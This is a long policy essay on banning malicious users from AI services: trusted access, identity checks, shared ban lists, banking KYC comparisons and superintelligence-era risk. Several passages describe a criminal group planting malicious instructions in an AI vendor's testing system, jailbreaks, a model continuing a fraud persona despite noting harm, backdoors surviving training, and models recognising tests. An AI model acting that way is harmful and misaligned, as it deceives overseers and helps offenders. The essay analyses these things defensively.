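Choosing the users is hard because the organisations that most need protection often have weak security. A large software company can probably keep its access secure, but a water utility may have one overworked technician and an old network. If the utility were given a powerful hacking tool, anyone who broke into its network could get the tool too. An AI developer can partly avoid this problem by favouring companies that make or defend software used by others, as Anthropic did with many of its new partners, but those companies then become attractive targets.

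### Attempts to get in

A Russian-speaking criminal group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, tried to use the AI industry's suppliers to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies, and hoped to make $1.5 million to $2.5 million from one victim's data. It then put malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing system, which exposed the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The group used those keys for further attacks and, in about four days, tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies. It tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model, but none worked.

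This is good evidence that withholding a model can stop a determined thief, but weaker evidence that trusted access can, because a thief has far more ways to get access to a model used by hundreds of organisations than to one that hasn't been released.

The absence of Mythos models from Anthropic's hacking cases is also weaker evidence for vetting than it seems, because the models had so few users. Suppose that 200 organisations each have 50 people using Mythos, and that 1 person in 10,000 is malicious, as in the earlier example of an invented provider. Even without vetting, those 10,000 people would include one offender on average, with a 37 percent chance of including none. Fable was also absent from the hacking cases, although anyone could sign up for it from June. The clean record may owe more to Fable's safeguards and recent release than to the vetting of Mythos users.

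Some people may already have bypassed the restrictions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents it had viewed, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems, but did not confirm that the access had occurred. The White House's suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos also rests on an anonymous source, so neither case is established.

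If Bloomberg's source was right, the breach lasted about two weeks before the public heard of it. Fortune (2026) wrote two days later that the forum members still had access. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune he wasn't surprised that the model had leaked so quickly. The forum members reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but a criminal group with the same access could have found many flaws in two weeks.

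### Small firms and poorer countries

Restricted access favours organisations that are already well defended. A company with a security department can fill in the forms, meet the login requirements and name the work it wants to do, but a dental practice can't, even though criminals attack dental practices too. Countries can also lose access for political reasons. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American order of June 2026 cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while Cisco and the security company Dragos kept access to the preview version of Mythos. A ministry in a poorer country can hardly rely on an American model for its defences if a wealthy ally's agency can suddenly lose access.

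Both companies reply that protection can reach people who never use the model. When the maker of a popular program fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme that lets approved companies, unlike other Daybreak users, use Daybreak in security products and services for their customers. A small firm could then buy the protection without applying for access itself. OpenAI also scans open-source projects for free, and had reached more than 1,000 by April.

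This answers much of the objection for widely used software. It does less for a regional hospital whose booking system was written by a local contractor ten years ago. No large vendor has a reason to examine that system, so somebody would have to pay a partner to do it. Anthropic accepts that the group with access is currently too small, and expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. It also warned in June that other companies would probably have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. A defender still waiting for approval by then will have lost most of the advantage that trusted access was meant to provide.

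### Approved users who turn

In security work, as in biology, genuine credentials don't show what someone will do with a model. Anthropic investigated an espionage operation in Changsha, China, whose operators included two university students. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job at another. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he or she had also broken into and extorted. An applicant could list such rewards as evidence of good character.

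Offenders can also take over someone else's verification. GTG-50020 sent victims to fake pages that relayed a real identity check. When a victim completed the check, the group captured the verified session and the documents. The group used this method to get into other online services, but it would also threaten any AI provider that accepts a remote check.

Defenders of trusted access can reply that an approved user has more to lose. The provider knows the person's name and often their employer, so a user caught committing a crime could be arrested as well as lose the account. Clients also won't hire a tester who has attacked them. These risks should deter many professionals, but not someone using a stolen identity or a government employee ordered to carry out the attack.

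The risk also grows as the scheme admits more users. If 100,000 organisations had 50 users each, and 1 user in 10,000 were malicious, the provider would admit 500 malicious users. A check that kept out nine in ten of them would still let in 50, each with a model that refuses very little. Monitoring therefore has to improve as the number of users grows, and it has to distinguish real attacks from the simulated ones that security workers run as part of their jobs.

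### The public version still has to refuse

Vetting protects a capability only if people can't get it from the public model. Since Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, anyone who found a universal jailbreak for Fable would have most of what the vetted users have, without applying. Before Fable 5 came out, government and private testers spent thousands of hours on its safeguards and found no such jailbreak. But Anthropic suspects no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

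Trusted access makes strong refusals easier to justify, because professionals whose requests the public model refuses can apply for the restricted one. Without that option, a provider would face more pressure to loosen the safeguards for everybody. That pressure is real, since Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. The argument holds only if honest professionals can get approval, so it fails for independent researchers who can't apply for Daybreak Red.

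Ordinary models also catch up with restricted ones. In Anthropic's tests, its general-purpose Opus 5.5, with safeguards switched off, scored 67.6 percent on a hacking benchmark where the restricted Mythos 5.1 had scored 61.7 percent. Anyone can sign up for Opus 5.5, so only its refusals and classifiers keep unvetted people from using that ability.

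## What a ban across all providers would require

An account ban applies only to one company's service. Someone banned by Anthropic can sign up for ChatGPT the same day, and OpenAI may never learn of the ban. A ban that applied to the person at every provider would raise two of the three shares in the formula for crime prevented, because fewer offenders would get back in and fewer would find a substitute. In the invented example with 1,000 offenders, raising both shares from 50 to 80 percent would increase the number of people stopped from 200 to 512.

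Most plans for a ban across all providers start from the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks follow. A complete system would need seven parts, and only fragments of them exist today.

| Part | What exists today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Checks on some accounts at Anthropic and OpenAI | A check on every user at every provider |
| One person tied to all their accounts | Investigators who link accounts case by case | An identifier that stays the same across accounts and companies |
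| Shared ban list | Government sanctions lists, and tips between companies | A common list with common grounds for being on it |
| Duties on resellers and cloud companies | US export rules about large customers tied to China and a few other countries | A duty to identify whoever uses the model |
| Records | Retention periods that each provider sets | A minimum period suited to investigations |
| Appeal | A form that goes to the company that imposed the ban | An outside reviewer whose decision binds every provider |
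| Cooperation between countries | Export controls and sanctions | An agreement that includes China |

### Rules for renting computers

The idea began with a 2023 proposal about companies that rent out computing power. As Ansari recounts, Egan and Heim argued that the US government should make these companies apply KYC to customers who develop advanced AI. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to spare ordinary customers, and would adjust it as the technology changed. Above the threshold, the cloud company would verify the customer, keep records and report high-risk cases. It could also suspend a customer at any time, which nobody can do with a chip the customer owns. Egan and Heim wanted to give the government early warning of dangerous models and close gaps in export controls. Their proposal focused on AI developers and had little to do with the people who would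 later use the models.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. It would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and report some large AI training runs, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). BIS, the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, presented the rule as a way to keep foreign hackers from using American cloud computers.

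Nearly three years later, the rule still seems to be only a proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as not enacted, but the entry is based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 article by a company that sells identity checks, also treats the final rule as not yet issued.

The rules Commerce has adopted mainly concern China. The Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for exporting advanced chips there. The buyer must have KYC procedures that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

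In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a further rule on data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also scrapped a 2025 export classification for AI model files.

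"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A criminal who rents a server with eight of these chips, enough to run many open-weight models, uses about 1 percent of the threshold.

Congress is considering two bills. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly. The House passed it in January, and according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), it was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

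None of these measures would let a provider identify who is typing into a chatbot. Ansari explains that this is harder because everyday use consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software, whereas a company that trains a large model is easy to identify and rents computers for a long time. Monitoring each request also intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring a training run.

### Whose face is it?

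Anthropic already has most of the tools needed to verify individuals' identities. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that it may check a user's identity when they want certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The user must show a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport or driver's licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, which Anthropic can view when needed, for instance to review an appeal.

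The checks seem to reach few people in practice. According to a spokesperson cited in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic had not banned the flagged users it would ask for documents, and the check gave them a way to appeal. A banned user who returns with a new email address may therefore not face an identity check until the new account also looks suspicious. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account did not raise suspicion at OpenAI.

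Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* that since April 2025 OpenAI has also required developers to verify an organisation with an identity document before they can use its advanced models through the API. Each document can verify one organisation every 90 days, so a person with a passport could verify about four a year, or eight with a driver's licence as well. This limit is a serious obstacle to mass registration but hardly affects an offender who needs one new account. At four verifications per passport a year, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese companies used to copy Claude would have required about 6,000 passports.

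To tie a person to all their accounts, a provider would have to recognise them even when they show a different document. Names don't work well because many people share them. Faces look more promising, but comparing every new user with a long list of banned people produces a great many false matches. Suppose that the list holds a million faces and that two different people match by mistake once in a million comparisons. An innocent new user then has a 63 percent chance of matching somebody on the list:

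1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

Even a system a thousand times as accurate would wrongly match about 100,000 of every 100 million innocent users. Faces could help confirm a match that a document number or other evidence had already suggested.

An identity company could reduce the loss of privacy by checking the passport itself and giving the AI provider only a code. But if a person has the same code everywhere, providers can use it to link all the person's accounts, including the harmless ones. If the person has a different code at each provider, only the identity company can extend a ban from one provider to another, so it would hold a directory of nearly everyone who uses AI.

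### A shared list and its mistakes

The most complete proposal for a common ban list comes from biology. In February 2026, Feldman and colleagues published a three-tier scheme for protein-design tools that combines vouching by research institutions, screening of results and monitoring of users. A person must review the case before anyone suspends a user. When one host revokes a user's access, the user's name goes onto a registry that the other hosts can see.

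The scheme gives institutions a reason to be careful, since a university that keeps vouching for people who cause trouble could lose access for all its staff. An institution can also sponsor scientists who have no employer, but it bears the risk. The scheme needs no new law. Feldman and colleagues think the extra effort is small because biologists already need approval for laboratory work, and most designs are useless without a laboratory.

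This argument is good for protein design but doesn't extend to general chatbots, because a user such as a retired plumber who wants help with a letter has no institution to vouch for him. Feldman and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that general-purpose models have legitimate uses for much of the population.

Companies sharing a ban list for general models would also need to agree on the grounds for a ban. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans include some for signing up from a country it doesn't serve. If other companies copied those bans, users could lose access to services that are legally available in their country.

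Sharing also makes each mistake much more harmful. Suppose five providers serve the same 100 million innocent people, and each wrongly bans 1 in 10,000 of them, independently of the others. About 50,000 people would lose one service if the providers kept separate lists, but all five if they shared a list. Providers could limit the harm by treating an entry as a reason to look more closely at the person, but then an offender could still get in.

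British banks and other firms already run a similar system, a shared fraud database managed by the nonprofit Cifas. A member can add someone who has not been convicted if it has evidence that it could confidently take to the police. The entry can last six years, during which other banks may refuse the person an account. Someone who disputes an entry can complain to the member, then to Cifas, and then to an independent ombudsman. AI users have no comparable ombudsman. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in half a year, and those users had to appeal to Anthropic itself.

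### Middlemen, records and borders

A provider can't check a customer against a ban list if a reseller hides who the customer is. The law could require legitimate resellers, such as cloud platforms that offer several companies' models, to identify their customers and check them against the list. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal includes a version of this requirement for foreign resellers of American cloud services. Sellers like Jet Night, which Google believes runs on stolen keys, would ignore it. The requirement might still help a little, because illegal resellers would have fewer innocent-looking ones to hide among.

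A ban would also depend on cloud companies, because running a large open-weight model requires rented computers and only cloud companies could notice a banned person doing it. They would have to identify much smaller customers than any current rule covers and inspect what those customers run, though many businesses rent computers precisely because the owner doesn't inspect their use.

Investigators also need records that are kept for longer than a crime takes to prepare. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge came eight months after the ban, and one Chinese campaign against Vietnamese targets lasted nine months. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and keeps consumers' chats for five years if they agree to let it train on them. Neither period is based on how long an investigation takes. Banks in the United States and the European Union generally keep customer records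 for five years, but five years of everybody's conversations would reveal much more. A provider could keep a banned user's identity, the reasons for the ban and the flagged messages for five years, and delete the rest much sooner.

The last requirement is agreement between governments. Banking has the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989. It sets common standards and publicly lists countries that fall short, which can make banks elsewhere reluctant to deal with them. AI has no equivalent. DeepSeek has no reason to honour a ban by OpenAI, and the hacker in Zhuhai moved to DeepSeek after OpenAI's safeguards got in the way. Ansari found no technical control on AI use that would be adequate against a capable state running its own model. A ban list that only American companies honour would protect only against offenders who can't or won't use Chinese models, and there will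 probably be fewer of these offenders as those models improve.

### What banking has achieved

Banks have identified customers and reported suspicious payments for decades, so their results are the best available evidence of what KYC can do. The results are poor by the usual measure, the share of criminal money that authorities seize. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze much less than 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016) estimated that EU countries provisionally seized 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1 percent. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, put the effect on criminal finances below 0.1 percent, and the cost of compliance at more than 100 times the money recovered.

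These figures measure recovered money, not prevented crime. A drug dealer who gives up because no bank will take the cash doesn't appear in them, and neither does a murder that detectives solve with bank records. The total amount of criminal money is also a rough guess. So KYC may achieve much more than the 0.1 percent figure suggests, but after decades nobody can show how much more. AI providers would have the same trouble proving that a universal ban worked.

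The harm to honest customers is easier to see. A bank can get a large fine for keeping a criminal but loses only one customer's business by turning away an honest person, so it has good reason to drop anyone who looks risky. In a 2018 report on the Bank Secrecy Act, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 80 percent of banks along the border with Mexico had closed accounts for reasons connected with money-laundering risk. The estimate doesn't measure how many customers were affected, but it shows how common the practice was among banks in a region with many cash businesses and a lot of cross-border trade. An AI provider fined for every criminal it admitted would have the same incentive, and security researchers and novelists who write about murder would be the obvious customers to drop.

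Some differences between AI and banking make bans easier to enforce in AI. A few companies run the strongest models, whereas thousands of banks have to cooperate against money laundering. An AI provider also sees what a customer is trying to do, while a bank may see only an amount and a recipient.

The differences that make KYC harder for AI seem more important to me than those. A launderer has to keep using banks for as long as they want to spend the money, which gives the authorities many chances to freeze it. Nobody can take back an answer from Claude once the user has read it, so KYC for AI would have to succeed earlier than it does in banking. Criminals would also have a better way around it, because anyone can download a model, but they can't easily set up a bank, which needs a licence and access to payment systems.

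### The price for everyone else

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts. If they must show a passport first, somebody can connect those conversations with their legal names. Anthropic says it uses the documents only to confirm who a user is, doesn't train on them, and leaves the images with Persona. But it says it will hand over data when the law requires it, and some countries punish homosexuality or criticism of the government. The Next Web notes that the facial geometry templates mentioned in Anthropic's policy may count as biometric data under US state laws. If this data leaks, users can't replace it as they would a password.

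In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that an attack on a contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had them because it reviewed appeals about users' ages, and Anthropic wants documents from flagged users for a similar purpose.

Universal checks would also end anonymous use. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might not ask a chatbot for advice if her name were attached to the question. Some people would switch to models that run on their own computers, as a commenter quoted by Wallstreetcn suggested when ChatGPT began asking for live selfies.

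Others couldn't pass the check. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Some people with ID would also fail, such as a refugee with a temporary permit, because Anthropic rejects expired documents, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs. Criminals, however, have already passed real identity checks by tricking victims into completing them.

Defenders of KYC reply that we accept all this from banks, and that a careful system could avoid most of it by checking only people who want risky capabilities. Toh and Jain propose three levels of access. Anyone could use modest systems for learning, even anonymously. More capable systems for research and business would require registration, with identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. The most powerful systems would be open only to vetted organisations, with full records.

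Checking identity only for restricted capabilities is the best answer to the privacy objection. If 1 in 200 users needs a restricted capability, a provider with 100 million users has to check only 500,000 people. This suits biology and hacking, where Anthropic and OpenAI already work roughly this way. But it no longer bans a person entirely, because someone banned from the restricted level could still use the ordinary one anonymously. Ordinary access was enough for the fake dating apps, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter also used ordinary ChatGPT. A provider can't fully keep criminals off its ordinary models while letting honest people use them anonymously.

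The levels may also be hard to separate. Toh and Jain assign a system to the highest level that any of their criteria indicates, and one criterion is autonomy. A system that works for long periods with authority to act alone is pushed towards the top level, even if its other abilities are unremarkable. Programming agents now sold by monthly subscription arguably fit that description. If regulators took the criterion literally, many ordinary programmers would need vetting.

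### Who may call a person malicious

Feldman and colleagues describe access to biological AI tools as "a privilege, not a right". That seems reasonable for software that can design a virus, but less convincing for a general assistant that people need to do their jobs. A company may normally choose its customers, and someone who loses one service can go to a competitor. Once every provider enforces the same ban list, one company's safety team can effectively punish someone without a trial by cutting them off from every service.

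Companies have the strongest claim to act first, because they hold the evidence and can ban a user within hours. The extortionist who hit 17 organisations in a month could have hit many more before a court reached a verdict. But a company may ban too readily to avoid bad publicity, or hesitate to ban a large customer. It usually knows little about the user beyond the conversations, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons.

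States already keep lists of people with whom companies may not do business. Feldman and colleagues would use several of these, including the US lists of sanctioned persons and foreign terrorist organisations, and would add anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. The criteria are clear, so providers would not have to judge anyone's character. But few of the offenders in the cases would already have been on such a list. Governments also misuse this kind of power. The Chinese official who wanted ChatGPT's help against the Japanese prime minister was part of an effort to silence critics, and a government like that would readily put critics on a list. A democracy can also exclude people far too broadly, as the US government did with its order of June 2026, which led to a worldwide shutdown.

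A court hears both sides and can tailor a ban to the person, for example as a condition of release from prison. But courts are slow and usually act after a crime. American courts would probably also limit the bans a legislature could impose. In Packingham v. North Carolina (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, because it kept them from too much lawful speech. A law that barred whole categories of people from AI would be open to the same challenge.

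Toh and Jain consider a similar question about who should assign AI systems to their three levels. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody verifies their work. Regulators have the authority but are slow and imprecise. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body. The same body could review bans on users, though it would need access to private conversations and enough staff to read them.

A sensible system would let the severity of a penalty determine who can impose it. A company could close its own account at once, on its own evidence. To put a person on the shared list, it would have to give the evidence to an outside reviewer, who would decide within days and tell the person why, unless that would endanger an investigation. The entry would expire after a fixed time unless a court made it permanent. Such a reviewer couldn't handle 11.4 million cases in half a year, so the list would have to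 be short and reserved for serious crime. Spammers and people in unsupported countries would stay off it and could still sign up with other providers.

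## What changes with AGI and superintelligence

Nobody has yet tried to keep criminals away from a superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence of how well a ban would work. Some findings from today's cases should carry over because they don't depend on how capable the model is. A developer won't be able to recall a model file that people have downloaded, a thief with a customer's API key will look like the customer, and an offender's prompts may not reveal their purpose.

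But how much an offender loses by being shut out does depend on the AI's capability. Many banned users today can go back to older methods of crime, which is one reason bans prevent less crime than the number of closed accounts suggests. An AGI would resemble a staff of competent professionals for the price of the computing. A gang that lost access to it could in principle recruit people instead, though that is slower and a recruit may talk to the police. A superintelligence might make possible crimes that no group of human experts could commit. Someone shut out of all superintelligent systems would have no older method of committing those crimes, so the third share in the formula for crime prevented would rise. Bans could then prevent more crime than they do now, but a single failed ban could also lead to far more damage.

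### When one success is enough

A provider that stops 99 percent of attempted frauds is doing very well. The same rate would be far too low for attempts to start a pandemic. If 100 people try, and the provider stops each attempt with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

To get the chance that at least one attempt succeeds below 1 percent, the provider would have to stop about 99.99 percent of attempts. If 10,000 people tried, the chance would be back at 63 percent even at that rate.

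The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. He hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crime and at cooperating. He calls the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, and whom no punishment deters, the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a world of 8 billion, that would be over 8,000 people, and stopping 99 percent of them would still leave over 80.

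The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, five semi-skilled people need a year to build a small nuclear bomb, and most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question, and the size of the apocalyptic residual is a guess. People in this group do exist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, cites Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But such attacks have been rare, perhaps because few people want mass death, or perhaps because most of those who do lack the skill. AI would make a large difference only if the second explanation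 is right.

Keeping out half of these people would reduce the risk by much less than half. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, or therefore how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could lie anywhere across six powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of a power, or 5 percent of that range. Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning to estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He was writing about changing people's motives, but the same arithmetic applies to access bans. A ban that kept out 99 in 100 attackers would cover two of the six powers and remove about a third of the risk.

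### What the independence assumption hides

The 63 percent figure assumes that each person's attempt succeeds or fails independently. If all 100 people use the same jailbreak, either all of them get through or none do. If that jailbreak has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success falls to 1 percent, but if it works, the provider would face 100 successful attackers at once.

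Combining safeguards gives less protection when they share a weakness. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. The chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many of them could fail under the same conditions.

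A provider's defences against criminals can similarly fail together. Refusal training and safety classifiers both depend on the text of the conversation, so a request that looks innocent may get past both. If two safeguards each stop 90 percent of attempts but fail on the same requests, together they still stop only 90 percent, not the 99 percent a provider would expect if it assumed their failures were independent. When only 90 percent are stopped, at least one success in 100 attempts is almost certain.

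People also learn from failure. Clymer and colleagues' risk model defines a single attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice with less than $30,000, which leaves time for many tries. Their hypothetical developer learns too, retraining its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and it assumes that it can bring a rising risk back under control within about a month. That delay is tolerable for fraud, but it would be far too long if a superintelligence could give someone a complete plan for a catastrophe in one conversation.

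Bostrom describes a system that near-perfect prevention might require, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags. He estimates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of global output. He acknowledges that such a system could protect despots and suppress unpopular beliefs, and he doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these risks.

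A provider can monitor a hosted model for misuse without any such device, but only until people can run the model at home. Barnett and colleagues hope that a halt to dangerous AI could exempt consumer computers, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous uses need very little computing power. The amount of surveillance a ban requires therefore depends largely on whether anyone can keep the model from spreading.

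### Guarding a few systems or preparing for many

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states can keep the most dangerous AI from terrorists, much as they have done with enriched uranium. The strongest models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments would license sales and track each chip, and a chip taken to an unauthorised country could switch itself off. Developers would protect their model files from thieves and disloyal staff, and check the identity of users who want access to dangerous capabilities. The paper also proposes an international agreement not to publish the files of any model with an expert virologist's abilities.

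This plan relies on rival states to deter each other with threats of sabotage. It does not aim to stop the most powerful states from stealing models, a goal the paper calls "implausible". More than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send talent abroad.

Some of these tools already exist. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to structured access or to limits on publishing model files. Securing the files against theft still needs significant work. Models that run only on approved hardware, or that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, don't exist yet, even as working prototypes. These ratings cover only the technology. Limits on publication would still fail if one country with a strong AI industry refused to join.

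Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep capable models from spreading, because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and training costs keep falling. A single leaked file can also suddenly undo the restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen what criminals attack. Against phishing, for example, email filters and safer browsers work no matter who or what wrote the message.

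The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) estimates that restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. It also points out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human can match, and that these tools were free to everyone and defenders came to rely on them. The essay acknowledges that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

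Software may be a favourable example for defenders, because its makers can often fix a flaw within days. But *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that power grids and water systems may run unpatched software for years or even decades, and that a new pathogen could spread long before anyone develops a cure. Neither side's argument fits every crime. Better defences are more promising against phishing, since criminals can already write convincing emails without superintelligence. Restricting the AI is very valuable against a pathogen that kills before doctors can respond, even if the restriction only works for a while.

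The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become an uncontrollable superintelligence, but they concede that if it did, restriction would look like an appealing and "possibly even a necessary" measure. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that restriction is not a permanent solution and recommends that governments use the time it gives them to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which seeks a middle way on open-weight models, argues that such preparation should reinforce controls on AI, not replace them.

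A simple calculation supports doing both. Suppose that AI safeguards stop 99 percent of 100 attempts to make a pathogen, and that companies which print DNA stop nine in ten of the rest. Each attempt then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

DNA screening is especially valuable because it examines the order and the buyer, not the conversation with the AI, so it should fail for different reasons than safeguards on the AI. But a superintelligence that was helping an attacker might also help them get past the screening, and the two safeguards would then tend to fail together.

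Such preparation is far from complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a political reason: protecting hospitals, schools and power grids takes money and cooperation among many agencies. A government can restrict AI by giving orders to a few companies, and the US order of June 2026 took only one letter.

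Faster AI progress could make the delay before open-weight models catch up more useful to defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* calculates that if AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times as fast, a decade of development would fit into a year. Open-weight models that trailed by six months would then be five years behind at today's pace. Defenders with the leading system could find and fix many flaws in those six months. But a hospital couldn't replace its old equipment ten times as fast, and vaccine trials would still take months.

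Some preparations could also backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open model releases, partly because they keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but accept that such releases might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice suits funding and regulation, which a government can reverse, but it works badly for open releases because nobody can undo them.

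### Could the AI decide whom to refuse?

A far more capable model might recognise criminals much better than today's safeguards do. If it could reliably tell a vaccine researcher from someone building a weapon, it could refuse people who meant harm and help everybody else, so the provider would have less need to ban anyone.

Better reasoning by AI models would solve some cases in which the provider already has the evidence and only needs to interpret it. OpenAI eventually connected the ScopeCreep malware developer's disposable accounts, but a stronger model comparing millions of conversations might have done so within hours. It might also have detected that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account resembled her first.

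In other cases the model lacks the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. Whether the email is for marketing or phishing may depend on a plan that exists only in the attacker's own software. However intelligent the model is, it can't deduce the email's purpose from text that fits both equally well.

Where the text does contain clues about intent, better inference helps. Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 people who ask for something dangerous intends harm. If today's model notices clues that are ten times as common among harmful users as among others, the chance that a user who shows them intends harm is about 1 percent. A better model might notice subtler clues that are 1,000 times as common among harmful users, which would raise that chance to about 50 percent.

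The provider could also supply the model with more facts. Some are easy to get. For example, an AI agent could ask the user to prove that they control a website, by placing a code on it, before testing the site's defences. Other facts are in people's search histories and private files. Narayanan and Kapoor object that giving the model access to these would give thieves more to steal, and would violate the security principle of granting each system only the access it needs.

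*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests a narrower kind of inspection. A provider might examine a user's raw records if a classifier flagged dangerous content just as the user's computing suddenly increased, unless the user was verified and had a legitimate reason for both. This would leave most private conversations unread but miss an offender who needed only one short answer.

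Sometimes the missing fact doesn't exist yet, because the user hasn't decided to attack anyone or a government hasn't yet turned a scientist's honest research into a weapon.

Even a model that recognises a crime may not refuse to help. In the dating-app fraud, Claude sometimes noted the harm in its reasoning but kept playing the invented person. Using a superintelligence as gatekeeper therefore assumes that its developer has made it refuse reliably. Clymer and colleagues make this assumption explicit, saying that their argument for a model's safety holds only if the model behaves in use as it did in tests and isn't merely pretending to share its developer's aims.

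Greater capability could make that assumption harder to check, because a system that can detect a criminal's cover story may also recognise a test. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can look for signs of it by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems. Dung and Mai are less confident, citing an experiment in which standard training failed to remove a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger. A gatekeeper with a backdoor could pass every refusal test and still help anyone who knew the trigger.

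The provider would also be unwise to drop its other safeguards. If the same model does the work and decides whom to refuse, a single flaw can compromise both. A separate monitor would help most if it came from a different developer or relied on different evidence.

### Harm that no user intended

An access ban can only exclude a person or group. Some of the harm that people fear from advanced AI would involve no malicious user to ban, because the system itself would act against the intentions of its makers and users.

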